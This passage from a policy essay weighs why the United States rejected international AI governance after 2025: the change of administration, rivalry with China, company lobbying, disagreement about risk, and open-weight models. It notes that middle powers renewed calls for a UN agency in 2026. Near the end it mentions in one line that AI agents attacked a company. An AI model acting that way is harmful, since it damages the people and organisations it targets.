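*The change of administration* explains why the United States turned against global governance. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the United States refused to sign in Paris three weeks later, and Kratsios spoke against global governance that September, nine months after Blinken's meeting. Trump's first administration had also blocked the Canadian and French plan for an advisory panel. But the change explains less well Britain's refusal, for which the British government gave different reasons, or the mild text that India negotiated a year later.

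*Competition with China* is harder to separate from this. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, so two possible causes of American impatience with safety rules arrived together. But rivalry was already intense in 2023, when the United States was restricting chip exports to China, and both countries still signed the Bletchley Declaration. In 2026, the two countries set up an incident channel. Competition seems to rule out agreements that would require either country to slow down and trust the other to do the same, but it leaves room for less demanding ones. It can even be a reason to join international bodies, as Wong and Fedasiuk argue.

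The documents give some support to *company lobbying* as an explanation. The New Delhi text favours voluntary measures led by industry. Company heads have also gained places beside national leaders, first at the G7 lunch and then on the AI for Good Global Commission, a body of about 44 members connected to the UN's telecommunications agency. But Altman's Senate testimony against prior approval came in May 2025, after the American refusal in Paris. In September 2026, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for common standards, and the US government still warned against global governance. The companies' public requests do not explain the refusal, though they may have argued for something else in private, or wanted standards without an authority to enforce them.

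Disagreement about the risk explains less than one might expect. The United States and China both accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023, and the American government later considered the risk from two models serious enough to warrant withdrawing them. Governments disagree more about priorities. Submissions to the UN dialogue suggest that many poorer countries want access to AI first. The Trump administration's priority is American leadership.

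The spread of open-weight models is a good practical objection to some designs, because an agency cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The spread also fits the timing of the decline, since open models became much more capable in 2025. But Kratsios and Trump objected to global authority itself, and did not base their argument on the difficulty of controlling downloads. Other governments became more ambitious in 2026, even though open models were then only months behind the frontier.

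American statements plainly show distrust of the UN, but that distrust does not fully explain which agreements the United States signed. It also did not sign the texts from two summits held outside the UN, the Paris summit of 2025 and Macron's in November 2026. It did sign in New Delhi, where the measures were voluntary, and it wrote its own statement for Pax Silica. Washington seems to care less about which institution is involved than about whether other countries could end up judging American companies.

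### What 2026 rules out

The leaders behind the Call for Control asked UN members to explore a new institution the day before Trump rejected a "globalist scheme". Their request during his presidency suggests that the change in US position was not the only reason other governments had lowered their ambitions. Open-weight models and competition with China also persisted. These conditions may have made an agency less likely to work, but they did not stop middle powers from asking for one.

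The stakes for those governments had changed. Within seven months of the New Delhi declaration, they had seen AI agents attack a company and learned that the US government could switch off models their own organisations used. The two events came so close together that nobody can say which mattered more. Both are reasons to want information and a vote, and middle powers give up little by asking for them, because most have few frontier developers to inspect. Their return is good evidence that the 2025 decline was reversible, but much weaker evidence that a country with a leading developer would accept inspection.

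Since January 2025, the American government has been willing to talk to China, sign voluntary texts and impose its own controls, but it has consistently refused to let an outside body decide what American companies may build. President Biden's administration was far friendlier to international discussion, yet the texts it signed at Bletchley and Seoul gave no outside body that power either. A future president could return to the language of those summits within weeks and still refuse to admit foreign inspectors.
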